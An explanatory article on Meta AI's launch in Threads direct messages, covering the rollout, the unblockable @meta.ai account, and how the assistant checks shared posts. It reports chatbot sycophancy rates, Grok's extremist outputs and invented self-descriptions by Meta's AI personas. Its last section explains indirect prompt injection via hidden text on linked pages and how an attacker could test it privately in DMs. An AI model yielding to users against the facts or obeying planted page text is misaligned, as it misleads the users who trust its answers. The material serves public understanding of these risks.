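# Meta AI in Threads direct messages

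## What Meta launched on 27 July 2026

Meta AI is the general-purpose AI assistant of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It answers questions, edits text and makes images, and people can use it in Meta's apps, in a standalone app and on the web. On 27 July 2026, Meta began adding the assistant to direct messages (DMs) on Threads, its text-based social network. Users who have the feature can open a one-to-one chat with Meta AI, send it a Threads post and ask questions about the post.

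The feature probably wasn't available to everyone at launch, although headlines that day said it was for "all users". Threads has had messaging for only a short time, and Meta never opened it to everyone at once.

### Threads and the late arrival of Meta AI

Meta launched Threads in July 2023. Fortune (2025) traces the timing to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, now X, where many people felt his changes had left an opening for a similar service. The two services still look much alike. A Threads post can hold up to 500 characters, according to *Threads*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Posts can also include links, photos, polls, videos of up to five minutes and a longer text attachment, and other users can like, repost, quote or reply to them.

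According to the same guide, people need an Instagram account to log in, but this looks out of date for at least part of the world. Wheeler (2025) reported in *Threads expands profile creation beyond Instagram users* that Threads dropped the requirement from its privacy policy in May 2025 and let newcomers join with an email address or phone number. The policy text that Wheeler quotes names Meta's Irish company as the service provider, so it is probably the European version, and other regions may have followed a different timetable.

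Threads had 500 million monthly active users in June 2026, according to the Meta press release in WebWire's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*. It had 450 million two months earlier and a little over 350 million in July 2025. Social Media Today compared the new total with roughly 550 million for X, a figure from the prospectus of X's parent company, SpaceX, but cautioned that X's figures fluctuate and mostly reach the public through Elon Musk's own posts. Monthly counts include anyone who visits even once in the month. In December 2025, Fortune put Threads' daily users at more than 150 million.

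Meta had already added the assistant to its other apps. It introduced Meta AI in Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp in September 2023, as a beta for users in the United States. In April 2024 the company expanded it to more than a dozen other countries and added it to the search bars of those apps and Facebook. The assistant reached the European Union in March 2025. According to an undated older copy of the Messenger website, Meta AI works "in select languages and countries only". The eSafety Commissioner explains that WhatsApp users can now ask the assistant questions in the same bar they use to search for old messages.

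Threads came last, nearly three years after the first beta. Most of that delay is explained by the fact that Threads had no inbox for private chats until July 2025. Meta AI did not reach Threads until May 2026, when Meta began a test in five countries that let users tag the assistant's account and get a public reply. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* likened this to Grok, the chatbot on X. Before 27 July, then, users in those five countries could ask Meta AI about a post publicly on Threads, while users elsewhere had to take the post to another app.

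### What the announcement promised

Users can send Meta AI Threads posts, images, links and videos, and then ask follow-up questions, according to a Meta statement quoted in Engadget's *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*. For example, someone who sees a post about a court ruling might send it to Meta AI, ask what the court decided, and then ask who brought the case. Threads users could already send posts by DM. In the web version, according to 9to5Mac, they tap the share button and then "Send to". Sending a post to Meta AI presumably works in much the same way.

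The promise covers only one-to-one chats. Threads also has group chats, but neither Engadget nor The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026) mentions the assistant joining them. Both outlets note that Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users already had a similar feature.

According to Engadget, Meta said it launched the feature because people had asked for more "context" from Meta AI without having to share their conversations publicly. Meta also said the DM version gives people "greater flexibility in how and where they interact with Meta AI".

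It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Meta explains many Threads features as answers to popular demand. Messaging was "one of the top requested features" when it arrived in 2025. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said the web inbox was the number one request, and the June 2026 release included more "highly-requested" additions. The launch reports give no figures for how many people wanted a private Meta AI or where they lived. Meta also has commercial reasons to put its assistant in front of more people, which it does not mention in its statement.

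Still, the explanation is plausible, since many people would rather not show strangers that they didn't understand a post. Meta had also released its feed controls the same way as the assistant, with a public version first and a private one a few months later. In February 2026 it introduced Dear Algo, which lets users post a request to see more or less of a topic in their feed. In June, citing feedback, it added Your Algo, which takes the same kind of request privately.

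The Next Web called the DM launch the less controversial half of Meta's plans for Threads, reasoning that private AI chat is "opt-in by definition". Users don't have to write to Meta AI, but they may not be able to remove it. The eSafety Commissioner's guide to Meta AI warns that people cannot turn the assistant off once it appears in Meta's apps, though they can mute chats with it. The guide describes those apps in general, and Meta has not made clear how far the warning applies to the Threads inbox.

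### Who could actually use it

Engadget and The Next Web both described a rollout starting on 27 July, although Engadget's headline has "all Threads users" messaging the assistant and The Next Web wrote that "all users can now" share posts with it. When Meta brought DMs to the web version of Threads in May 2026, PhoneArena's *Meta is patching a major Threads oversight, and it's about time* explained that only people in the first group would see the paper-plane icon that opens the inbox, and that others would have to wait. Neither Engadget nor The Next Web gave an end date for the July rollout. Four months later it has very likely finished, but on 27 July "all users" described who would eventually get the feature, not who already had it.

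A bigger difficulty is that the chat with Meta AI sits among a user's DMs, and some Threads users had no DMs.

Meta's executives did not want direct messages in Threads at first. In 2023 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued that people would end up with two redundant message threads with each friend, one in each app, according to Engadget's *Two years later, Meta is making DMs on Threads official*. Threads users who wanted to talk privately had to use their Instagram inbox. That made less sense as people's connections on the two apps diverged. By mid-2025 more than a third of daily Threads users who had connections there followed mostly different accounts from the ones they followed on Instagram, according to Meta's *Introducing Messaging and Highlighted Perspectives on Threads* (2025).

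Meta tested a Threads inbox in June 2025 and launched it on 1 July. The Next Web later dated the launch to June, perhaps because of the test, but MacRumors' *Threads Gets Direct Messages* (2025) confirms the July date. At first, users had to be 18 or older and could message only their Threads followers or mutual followers on Instagram. EMARKETER's *Meta rolls out DMs, highlights on Threads to boost user engagement*, relying on TechCrunch, reported that the launch excluded Australia, Japan, the EU and the UK, and that the chats lacked WhatsApp's encryption. ITP Live's *Threads Introduces Direct Messaging, Underscoring Its Evolution Beyond Instagram* listed the same exceptions and tied them to "the initial phase".

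Meta expanded the inbox over the following months. In September 2025 it said that users would soon be able to message people they did not follow. These messages go to a separate requests folder, where Threads disables links and media, and users can choose not to receive them at all. In mid-October Meta introduced group chats of up to 50 people and extended messaging to the EU. *Threads messaging to be rolled out in Ireland over ‘next few days’* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported that Meta said the inbox would reach Ireland within days, the same timing it gave for the rest of the EU.

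The EU had Threads DMs well before Meta added the assistant to them, but it is unclear whether the UK, Japan and Australia had them by 27 July. Meta's running post on messaging prominently announces the EU expansion but does not mention the other three, either as exceptions in July 2025 or as later additions. They may have received DMs without an announcement. The latest evidence before the launch is from May 2026, when Threads said, according to 9to5Mac, that web DMs would "soon" expand to "most countries" for users 18 and older. That wording allows for exceptions, but it concerned the web version, and DMs in the phone app may already have reached more countries. Meta was not generally withholding new Threads features from the UK or Australia, since both were among the first five countries to get Your Algo in June.

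Having DMs on Threads did not guarantee having the assistant in them. The EU is the place to check, because Meta had delayed Threads there while it dealt with regulators, and later delayed Meta AI and then DMs. The launch reports describe a global release and name no excluded country. Europa Press' *El asistente Meta AI se incorpora a los mensajes directos de Threads* (2026), published on 28 July by the news agency's Madrid newsroom, also reports the launch without excluding Spain or the EU. However, it is weak evidence that users in Madrid had the feature that week, because it follows a Meta communiqué and this copy ran on the agency's site for Latin American news. Meta warns on a help page for the assistant that some features may not yet be available in a reader's area.

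Age is the clearer limit on who could use the assistant. Teenagers can use Threads from age 16 in Australia, under that country's social media law, and from 13 in most other places. But DMs began as an adults-only feature, and the May 2026 notice about the web inbox still specified users aged 18 and older. Meta could have dropped the rule in the eleven or so weeks between that notice and the assistant's launch, but none of the launch reports mentions such a change, which would itself have been news. If the rule still applied, "all users" did not include minors.

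It is safest to say that Meta began giving the assistant to adults who had Threads DMs and intended to do so worldwide. The number of people eligible is unknown, but it is lower than the 500 million monthly users, because that total includes teenagers and people in countries without DMs.

Use of the inbox was also light. Meta reported in May 2026 that people were sending around 350 million DMs a week on Threads, 30% more than at the start of the year, according to Global Dating Insights. Threads had at least 450 million monthly users by then, so the average was less than one message per user per week. Since conversations usually take several messages, most users probably sent none in a typical week. Meta was adding its assistant to a part of the app that many users seldom opened, and being able to ask privately about a post might give some of them a first reason to open it.

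As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have changed the feature since its launch, or to have announced that it would extend the assistant to Threads group chats, open it to under-18s or withdraw it from any country. Meta has released a Threads app for its Quest virtual reality headsets, a month after bringing Threads to its Ray-Ban Display glasses. It still says that more than 500 million people use Threads each month.

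## The public @meta.ai account and the missing block button

Meta announced the public version of the assistant on 12 May 2026, almost eleven weeks before the DM launch. The announcement was half a sentence in an update to *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's post about the language model it had released in April. Most of the update covered voice chat, shopping and smart glasses, but Meta also wrote that it was testing "@meta.ai mentions in Threads posts and replies". The same sentence introduced "side chats", which let a member of a group chat ask Meta AI about the discussion without showing the answer to the group. Meta was therefore already testing private answers in its other apps when it chose public ones for Threads.

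### Who can ask and who can see the answer

To use the feature, a person needs a public Threads account in Argentina, Malaysia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or Singapore. They tag @meta.ai with a question in a post or reply, and the assistant replies publicly from its own account. Meta's suggested questions included where to stream a movie and why people were talking about the World Cup. Social Media Today reported that the replies would be text-only for now, although Meta AI can make images elsewhere.

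Meta did not explain why the account has to be public. A likely reason is that a public answer could reveal what a private profile's post was about, when only approved followers can read that post. The rule also keeps out many younger teenagers. According to Instagram's *Share fresh takes and connect through conversation with Threads*, the app preselects a private profile for new users under 16, although they can choose a public one.

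People who never saw the original conversation can read the assistant's answer on the @meta.ai profile, which is open to anyone in the app. Threads shows every account's replies in a tab on its profile. Deleting the question may not remove the answer, because Threads keeps other accounts' replies when a user deletes a post, and Meta has not announced an exception for its assistant. A naive or personal question could therefore leave a trace on the @meta.ai profile.

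Someone may tag the assistant to ask about a stranger's post. Engadget observed that nearly every viral post on X attracts a prominent reply asking Grok whether it is true. If Threads users do the same, authors will find AI-written comments they never asked for under their posts.

### What happened on 12 May

People outside the five countries could not tag @meta.ai, but they could open its profile and read its posts. Many of them quickly discovered that they could not block it as they could any other Threads account. Angry replies filled its first post, according to Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot*. MediaPost's *Threads Tests AI Integration, Angers Users* quoted several, including "Either I get to block you or I uninstall this godforsaken app."

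Reporting an account for spam on Threads normally ends with an offer to block it, so some users tried to block @meta.ai that way, but the block did not take effect. Engadget's reporter, Karissa Bell, tried the same route and never got the offer. In The Verge, Peters (2026), *Meta won’t let you block its AI account on Threads*, found no block option in the profile's menu and wrote that users who did see one got errors when they tried it. It looks more like Meta had restricted blocking for this account and left a stray button in some menus than like it had forgotten to add the button.

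By the end of the day "Users cannot block Meta AI" was the top trend on Threads, with more than a million posts by the app's own count. In *Meta’s Unblockable AI Bot Sparks User Revolt on Threads*, da Costa called them "protest posts", but the counter covered all posts about the topic, which would include jokes, explanations and several posts by the same person. Even if each post came from a different person, those people would make up only about 0.2% of the roughly 450 million who used Threads each month that spring. But many people on any social network read without posting, and a million posts in less than a day is a lot for a beta that most users could not try.

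The trend then seems to have disappeared. Peters reported that Bell could no longer see it and that he could not see it either. This evidence is limited to what two reporters saw in their own apps, and Threads may not show everyone the same trends. Peters did not claim that Meta had removed it, and trends often drop off such lists. Meta's published answer to The Verge did not mention the trend.

### What the existing controls do

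Meta responded to the complaints by pointing to existing controls. Christine Pai, a company spokesperson, told Peters that "users can manage their Meta AI experience during the test." She said people who wanted to see "fewer" of the assistant's replies could mute or hide them, or choose "Not interested" on any of its posts. Bell had asked Meta why it had withheld the block button, but neither her article nor Peters's includes a reason.

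Muting should be enough for people who just don't want to see the account, but it is uncertain how completely it works. Instagram says that when users mute someone they follow, that person's posts and replies no longer appear in their feed, and the person does not find out. If this works the same way for accounts that users don't follow, muting @meta.ai should clear it from the feed. However, The Next Web reported that users can mute replies or click "Not interested" but that the AI's posts "continue to appear in the feed". Pai's word "fewer" also suggests that some posts remain, though she was describing several controls at once. None of the reports from May or July describes a reporter muting the account and checking the result. Instagram's explanation also covers only the feed, so a user who opens a conversation might still find the assistant's replies there.

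"Not interested" is a weaker tool because it hides one post at a time and only informs later recommendations. Threads orders its feed by predicting which posts each user will like, click on or reply to. Meta explains in *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, last updated in March 2025, that hiding a post removes it from the feed and "helps to limit" similar content. "Not interested" probably works similarly, so another @meta.ai post could still appear the next day. Switching to the Following feed, which shows only accounts the user follows, newest first, is more reliable. However, it removes all recommended posts, including those written by people, and would not hide posts in which friends tag the assistant.

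Muting and "Not interested" change only what the user sees. To hide a reply from other people as well, the author of a post can open the reply's menu and choose "Hide for everyone". But the author has to do this for each new reply, and others may read it before the author notices it.

It is also not entirely clear which replies an author can hide. Instagram describes the option as applying to replies made "directly" to one's post. When a stranger replies to a post and tags @meta.ai, the assistant presumably answers the stranger, one level further down. Meta told Engadget that people can hide replies to their own posts if someone brings in the AI, which could mean the assistant's answer or only the stranger's reply that prompted it. Hiding the stranger's reply might hide the answer too, but the author would then have to hide a person's comment to remove the assistant's.

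Two ordinary Threads settings might help, although Pai did not mention them. Users can filter out words of their choice, which hides matching posts from their feed and moves matching replies to a covered section below their own posts. A filter for "meta.ai" might catch posts and replies that tag the assistant, but it would miss the assistant's answers unless they contained the term. Authors can also allow replies only from profiles they follow, which would stop strangers from summoning the assistant under a post but would also block all their other replies.

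### Why critics wanted a block

Unlike a mute, a block on Threads restricts the blocked account, which can no longer see the user's posts, find their profile, mention them or message them. If the blocked account replies to one of the user's posts, nobody else can see the reply. The block also applies to the Instagram account linked to the Threads profile.

If these rules applied to @meta.ai, its answers under a user's posts would be invisible to everyone, and the user would not have to look for them. This is the best argument against accepting a mute as a substitute for a block. Suppose someone writes about an illness and a stranger tags the assistant to ask whether the story is plausible. If the writer has muted @meta.ai, their audience can still see the answer, but the writer may not. Muting could leave the writer worse off than before, because they would not know there was anything to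 hide or correct.

Critics also objected that Meta had exempted its own account from a rule that covers every other account on Threads. Da Costa described blocking as one of social media's "most fundamental rules". Even people who had no particular objection to AI could object to this exemption. Meta's other apps had no off switch for the assistant either. Fortune (2024) found that Facebook and Instagram users could mute it in the search bar for 15 minutes or longer, but that muting did not remove it completely.

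In those apps, though, the assistant was part of the search bar. On Threads, Meta gave it a profile, a handle and posts in the feed, like a person's account. Users understandably tried to block it as they would a person.

Meta may have had a practical reason to refuse. If many users blocked @meta.ai, people who tagged it under those users' posts would see no answer and might think the feature was broken. But the same kind of gap already appears on Threads whenever one person blocks another, and Meta could have shown a short notice to the person asking. Meta has not explained its decision, so it is hard to tell whether it was worried about confusion or about how many people would block the account.

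Blocking @meta.ai would stop the account from appearing under a user's posts, which is less than some supporters of a block probably hoped for. It would not keep their public posts away from Meta AI, and it is unlikely to affect Meta's other uses of the same text. In its April announcement of Muse Spark, Meta said the model would over time support features that cite content people share on Instagram, Facebook and Threads. Since July, anyone who has the DM feature can also send a post to the assistant privately. Still, the request for a block is modest, and Meta has not explained why it would be hard to grant.

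### Grok, Bluesky and Instagram's AI profiles

Grok, the obvious model for @meta.ai, shows how a public chatbot can go wrong. In its report on the Threads test, Engadget recalled that Grok had produced pro-Nazi rants, fawning praise for Elon Musk and a large amount of child abuse material. MediaPost noted that it had also called itself "MechaHitler". X has blamed some of these failures on users who manipulated the chatbot.

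Both outlets considered Meta more careful with safeguards than X, and the text-only rule prevents @meta.ai from posting abusive images. Manipulation is harder to prevent. If people trick the chatbot into writing something, the reply appears publicly under Meta's name, which gives them an audience. The Engadget and Next Web reports on the DM launch mention no comparable scandal in the first eleven weeks of the Threads test. That is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only five countries, and English-language technology sites could easily have missed a bad answer in Malay, Arabic or Spanish.

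Many users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X and Threads, blocked an AI assistant when they had the option. Jay Graber, Bluesky's former chief executive and now its chief innovation officer, had announced the assistant as a way to help people build custom feeds. Its account had posted only an introduction when it became the second most blocked on the network, after US Vice President JD Vance's, according to Engadget. The assistant had not yet given any answers to object to, so many people evidently block AI accounts on principle. Meta could have expected a similar reaction on Threads, where mass blocking in the first week would have cut off much of the test's potential audience. This is a plausible motive for leaving out the button, but there is no direct evidence that Meta reasoned this way.

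A more awkward precedent for Meta is its own earlier set of AI-run Instagram profiles, which had invented personalities. They drew wide attention at the start of 2025, when the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah published screenshots of her chat with one, "Liz", which presented itself as a "Black queer momma". Fortune (2025) reported that when asked about its origins, the chatbot described a team of ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. This answer made the profile look absurd, but it is poor evidence about who built the chatbot, because chatbots often make up such details.

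Users could not block those profiles either. Meta called that a "bug" and quickly shut the project down. The profiles were more provocative than @meta.ai because they imitated people with a race, a family and a sexuality, while @meta.ai is openly a company product. Meta has not called the missing block on Threads a bug, though after the Instagram episode it almost certainly knew that people would want to block the account. It offered other controls instead, and months later users still could not block @meta.ai.

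### Is the private version less contentious?

The Next Web argues that DMs are less controversial because they are opt-in, which fits the May backlash well. People objected to an account they had not invited and could not remove. An answer in a private chat doesn't appear under anyone's post or in a stranger's feed.

The argument is weaker as a judgement about harm, because tagging @meta.ai in public is voluntary too. The people who had no choice were the onlookers and the people whose posts were being discussed, and DMs only partly change things for the second group. A user can still send the assistant someone else's post without asking, and the poster will probably never know. The poster is spared a public comment but also loses the chance to respond.

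If the assistant misreads a post in public, the author or anyone else can correct it underneath. In a private chat, only the person who asked sees the error, and they asked because they did not understand the post. People are also likely to write more personal things in a private chat, which raises questions about data and safety that a public reply about the World Cup does not. The Next Web pointed to alerts Meta introduced for parents whose teenagers discuss self-harm with the assistant. The DM version attracts less anger because its problems are harder for other people to see.

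### Where the test stands

Meta was still running the public test when it launched the DM feature on 27 July, and users still could not block the account. They could mute it or click "Not interested", as in May. The test was probably still limited to the same five countries. Engadget reported that people could tag the account "in those regions", though it also wrote that the test had "initially" started there, which might suggest that Meta had since added others.

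Since then, Meta does not appear to have announced a block button, an expansion to more countries or an end to the test. In May, Pai described the controls as those available "during the test". That wording did not rule out a block button in a wider release, but Meta has not publicly committed to adding one.

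## How Meta AI answers a question about a shared post

Suppose a Threads user sees a post saying that the city council has banned dogs from every public park. The post has a photo of a "No dogs" sign and a link to a local news site. The user sends it to Meta AI and asks whether it is true, then whether the ban covers the park near their home. In this invented example, the council has closed only one park to dogs, until the birds there finish nesting, and the author explained this in a reply under the post.

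Meta has said that Threads users can send Meta AI a post and ask follow-up questions about it, but it has not described how Meta AI produces its answers there. The best evidence about those steps comes from Meta AI's own website, and some of them are unknown outside Meta.

### What the model receives

The language model behind Meta AI needs the post, the question and the earlier messages in the chat. Without those messages, a question about whether "it" covers a particular park would make no sense. Meta encouraged this kind of extended conversation on Threads in the launch statement quoted by Engadget, inviting people to "explore a topic in more depth" one-to-one.

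It is unknown how the post reaches Meta AI. Threads might copy the text and picture into the chat, or it might pass on an ID that lets Meta's system look up the post. In April 2026, the Meta AI chatbot on its website could already look up posts. Willison (2026), a programmer, asked it what tools it had and published highlights from its 16 detailed descriptions in *Meta’s new model is Muse Spark*. One tool downloads the pictures or videos in a Facebook, Instagram or Threads post, given the post's ID. Chatbots sometimes make up details about themselves, but Willison tried several of the tools, including one that runs code and one that locates objects in pictures, and they worked.

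The method could determine whether Meta AI describes the dog ban correctly. If Threads copies only the post, the model doesn't receive the reply in which the author explains that the ban covers one park. If Threads passes an ID instead, the system could in principle also fetch that reply, the date and the author's other posts. Meta has not listed which parts of a post it passes on.

It is also unknown whether the model receives any information about the person asking. On the website, the tool for searching Meta's apps returned only posts that the user had permission to view, so it must identify the user's account, but the model may not receive the user's home city or the accounts they follow. Without a location, the model can't determine which park is "near my home" and should ask the user.

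A shared post and an ordinary chat are unlikely to come near the limit on how much text the model can process at once. According to *Life After Llama*, an article on Muse Spark's release, the original model accepted up to 262,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time, which is very roughly 200,000 English words. Threads may set a lower limit, however.

### How Muse Spark processes the post

Meta describes Muse Spark as "natively multimodal", meaning it was built from the start to work with images as well as text. In Meta's example, a user photographs an airport snack shelf and asks which snacks have the most protein. When Willison uploaded a photo of pelicans on rocks and asked for a count, Meta AI answered 25 and put a numbered marker on each bird so he could check the result.

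Muse Spark could therefore very likely read the "No dogs" sign, but that would not establish the photo's date or which park it shows. Many misleading posts pair a genuine picture with a false caption, so a model can read the picture perfectly and still give a wrong answer about the post.

Meta AI's app and website offer two main modes. Instant gives a quick answer, while Thinking has the model work through intermediate steps first. Meta trained Muse Spark to keep those steps short by rewarding correct answers and penalising long reasoning. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model at first improved by reasoning for longer. It then began to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by reasoning for longer again.

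For harder questions, Meta AI can run several subagents in parallel on different parts of the task. Meta gives the example of planning a family trip to Florida, where one agent drafts the itinerary, another compares destinations and a third looks for children's activities. For the dog ban, one subagent might search the council's website while another searches for news reports. According to the description Willison obtained, a subagent returns only its final text. The main model would then receive a summary of the council's notice, not the notice itself, and might not catch a mistake in the summary.

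All of this is documented for Meta AI outside Threads. In April Meta said it would bring the new modes to Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, WhatsApp and its glasses, but did not list Threads. In May it said Muse Spark was also coming to Threads, but did not mention modes there. For its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta tested the model in its Thinking configuration. If the Threads inbox uses something like Instant to keep replies fast, its answers may be worse than Meta's test results suggest.

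### Where Meta AI can look for the facts

To check a council vote from last night, Meta AI has to search the web, because the vote is too recent to be in the model's training data. Willison's list includes one tool for searching the web through an unnamed search engine, one for opening a page from the results, and one for finding particular words on the page. In the example, Meta AI could search for the city's name and "dog ban", open the council's notice and look for the names of the parks.

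Nobody has documented these tools for Threads DMs. Meta very probably included web search, since an assistant without it could say little about the news, which is much of what people would want to check. But the model may not use it for every question, and a user who gets an answer without sources can't easily tell whether Meta AI looked anything up.

Meta AI's website can also search public and other viewable posts on Instagram, Threads and Facebook. Willison's list describes this as a "semantic" search, one that matches meaning rather than exact words. It covers posts since the start of 2025 and can filter them by who wrote, liked or commented on them. Meta promotes the use of public posts as a way to find out what locals recommend or what people are "buzzing about".

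These posts can help or mislead a fact-check. The council may have announced the closure on its own Threads account, which would settle the question. But if hundreds of people have repeated the claim about a citywide ban, the search may return many posts that agree because their authors copied the same mistake. Meta has not explained how its assistant weighs popular posts against news reports or official pages.

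### The answer and the follow-up

A good answer to the first question would be that the post is mostly wrong, because the council has closed one park for the nesting season. It would include a link to the notice. Meta has promised to credit people whose posts appear in its assistant's answers, but it is unknown whether answers in Threads DMs show any sources.

When the user asks about the park near their home, the model receives its first answer along with the new question. The user doesn't have to repeat themselves, but an early mistake can carry over. If Meta AI has wrongly confirmed a citywide ban, it could easily go on to tell the user, also wrongly, that the ban covers their park.

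Users can also push the model towards a mistake, for example by replying, "But I've seen the signs everywhere." Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) measures how often the updated model went along with users when it should have disagreed. It did so in 49.2% of cases, down from 57.9% for the original Muse Spark. The rate was 45.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Meta deliberately chose difficult conversations, so these figures don't mean that Meta AI gives in to half of its users, but they suggest that a neutral question is safer than "This is true, right?"

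Muse Spark 1.1 made the opposite mistake slightly more often than its predecessor, wrongly pushing back in 13.9% of cases compared with 10.7%. Meta AI may therefore sometimes defend a flawed first answer when someone correctly points out the flaw.

### Which model is answering

Meta has not said which model answers in Threads DMs. The best guess is that the assistant launched with Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released on 9 July 2026, 18 days before the assistant began rolling out to the inbox. Meta described it as the updated model powering Meta AI. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, Meta promised major gains in using tools and understanding images, both of which would help with shared posts.

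It is less clear which model users get now. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported its release only in Muse Code, Meta's coding product, and in the API that developers use to access the model. Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it calls its most capable models, in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* says that they are available to developers and coding subscribers and that Muse Wonder will soon power more of Muse, but it doesn't mention Threads or Meta AI.

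Muse is also the name of a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September. The agent carries out tasks with a web browser running on a machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It is a separate product from Meta AI, so an upgrade to the agent is not evidence that Meta AI in Threads has been upgraded.

Meta may care more about cost than about using its strongest model in Threads messages. In November it released Muse Ember, which Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) says matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. A cheap model would suit a free assistant with a very large audience, but Meta designed Ember for repetitive agent work, such as extracting information from long documents. Meta could also switch models in Threads without telling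 anyone.

In November 2026 the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index and Muse Ember 36, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Willison reported a score of 52 for the original Muse Spark in April. Artificial Analysis has probably changed the scale since then, because otherwise Meta's newer and more capable model would have scored lower than its first one. The index combines general tests and doesn't measure how well a model checks social media posts.

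### How accurate are chatbots at checking posts and news?

No one appears to have published a test of Meta AI's answers in Threads DMs. The closest evidence comes from X, where people have been asking Grok about posts in public since 2025.

*Fact-check?* (2026) summarises a study that counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025, or more than 6,000 a day. The researchers also hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts and compared their verdicts with those of Grok-3, the version at the time. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% between the fact-checkers themselves.

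The fact-checkers disagreed with each other almost as often as Grok disagreed with them, which suggests that many of the posts had no obvious verdict. Grok's 42% disagreement rate therefore doesn't mean it was wrong on 42% of the posts. The gap of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance in a sample of 188. The result is encouraging for chatbots, but agreement with people who often disagree is a weak measure of accuracy. Grok and the fact-checkers could also have made the same mistakes.

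The study shows that a chatbot can come close to an individual fact-checker on this kind of task. It is weaker evidence about Meta AI, which uses a different model and may have different search tools. Muse Spark is newer than Grok-3, which might help, but Threads could give it less of the surrounding conversation than X gives Grok.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers chatbots' answers to questions about news rather than shared posts. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major problems with accuracy in 20%. The accuracy figure is the most relevant to someone who just wants to know whether a claim is true. The study did not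 include Meta AI, and the companies have since replaced the models tested. But its finding about sources is a good reason to open the links in an answer before trusting it.

Only one of these outside tests, an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, covered Meta AI. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put ten false claims to each of ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. Meta AI repeated the false claim in 40% of its answers, compared with an average of 35%. The audit is a poor guide to Meta AI's accuracy today. It used just 30 answers per chatbot, so Meta AI's underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Only a third of the prompts resembled a sincere "Is this true?", and Meta AI was still using Llama, an older family of models.

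Meta's own tests cover the relevant family of models, but not the task of answering questions about shared posts. The original Muse Spark scored 70.8 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (78.0) but ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (51.0) and GPT-5.4 (47.8). Those questions have settled answers, while a question about a new rumour, such as one about a city council, may not have one, at least for the first few hours.

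Muse Spark 1.1 is also better than the original at indicating when it might be wrong. Meta asked several models to give a confidence score with each answer to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and compared the scores with how often the answers were right. The typical gap was 23.4 percentage points for Muse Spark 1.1, the best result among the models tested, and 50.3 for the original. A gap of 23.4 points is still large, since an answer given with 80% confidence might be right less than 60% of the time. Threads users may not see a confidence score unless they ask for one.

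Meta AI is probably useful for a first check of an ordinary claim, and much better than it was during NewsGuard's audit. None of these tests is enough to estimate an error rate for Threads DMs. Anyone with something at stake would still do better to read the council's notice.

### When the post loses its context

The dog post is easy to get wrong because the important information is in a reply. This problem is fairly common on Threads. Posts are short, so people often split an argument across several, and a user who shares one of them may be sending Meta AI only part of the argument. A post that answers or quotes another can also be missing context. For example, "This is completely false" could be a lie or a helpful correction, depending on what it refers to.

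Meta AI may also misread jokes. If the author regularly posts satire about the council, most followers will recognise the dog ban as a joke, but Meta AI might accurately report that there is no such ban without recognising the joke. Or, if it finds a genuine notice about one park and the sign in the photo looks authentic, it may treat them as confirmation of the whole claim.

Muse Spark 1.1 has a related weakness even when it receives everything it needs. Meta used an automated auditor to put several models through 173 scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour, and had another model score the conversations from 1 (best) to 10. On "input hallucination", which presumably means misreporting what the model was given or inventing parts of it, Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 1.67, compared with 1.34 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.22 for GPT-5.5. Meta named input hallucination as the main area for improvement.

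The scores are low on a ten-point scale, and the scenarios were not typical chats. But this kind of mistake is a particular problem for a tool that explains posts.

Users can reduce the risk by also sending the replies or the quoted post, or by asking Meta AI to repeat what the post says before judging it. If its answer leaves out the author's explanation, the model probably never received it. Meta could make this easier to check by showing users which parts of a post it has passed to the model.

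### When a shared page contains instructions

The dog post also links to a news site. Meta AI may open the link to check the claim, and the model then receives the page's text. Suppose the page contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for AI assistants to describe the ban as confirmed. A person would not see it, but the model might follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's question and the page's text in the same input, and cannot always distinguish instructions from material it should only read.

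The original Muse Spark was fairly easy to attack in this way, and Meta acknowledged the problem. Version 1.1 is much harder to attack. In AgentDojo, a test in which attackers try to make an AI agent misuse its tools, the share of attacks that worked on the first attempt fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. The share that worked within five attempts fell from 33.8% to 2.5%.

Muse Spark 1.1 is still vulnerable to persistent attackers. The security company GraySwan tested the models with its own private collection of attacks. It succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1 only 0.3% of the time with a single attack per target, but against 23.8% of targets when it tried 100 different attacks. That is much lower than the 66.6% for the original Muse Spark, but higher than the 9.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

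Anyone with the DM feature who wants to mislead Threads users can send their own page to Meta AI, see whether the hidden text works, and revise it until it does. They can then post the link publicly. Other users won't see the tests because they happen in a private chat, though Meta may be able to detect them.

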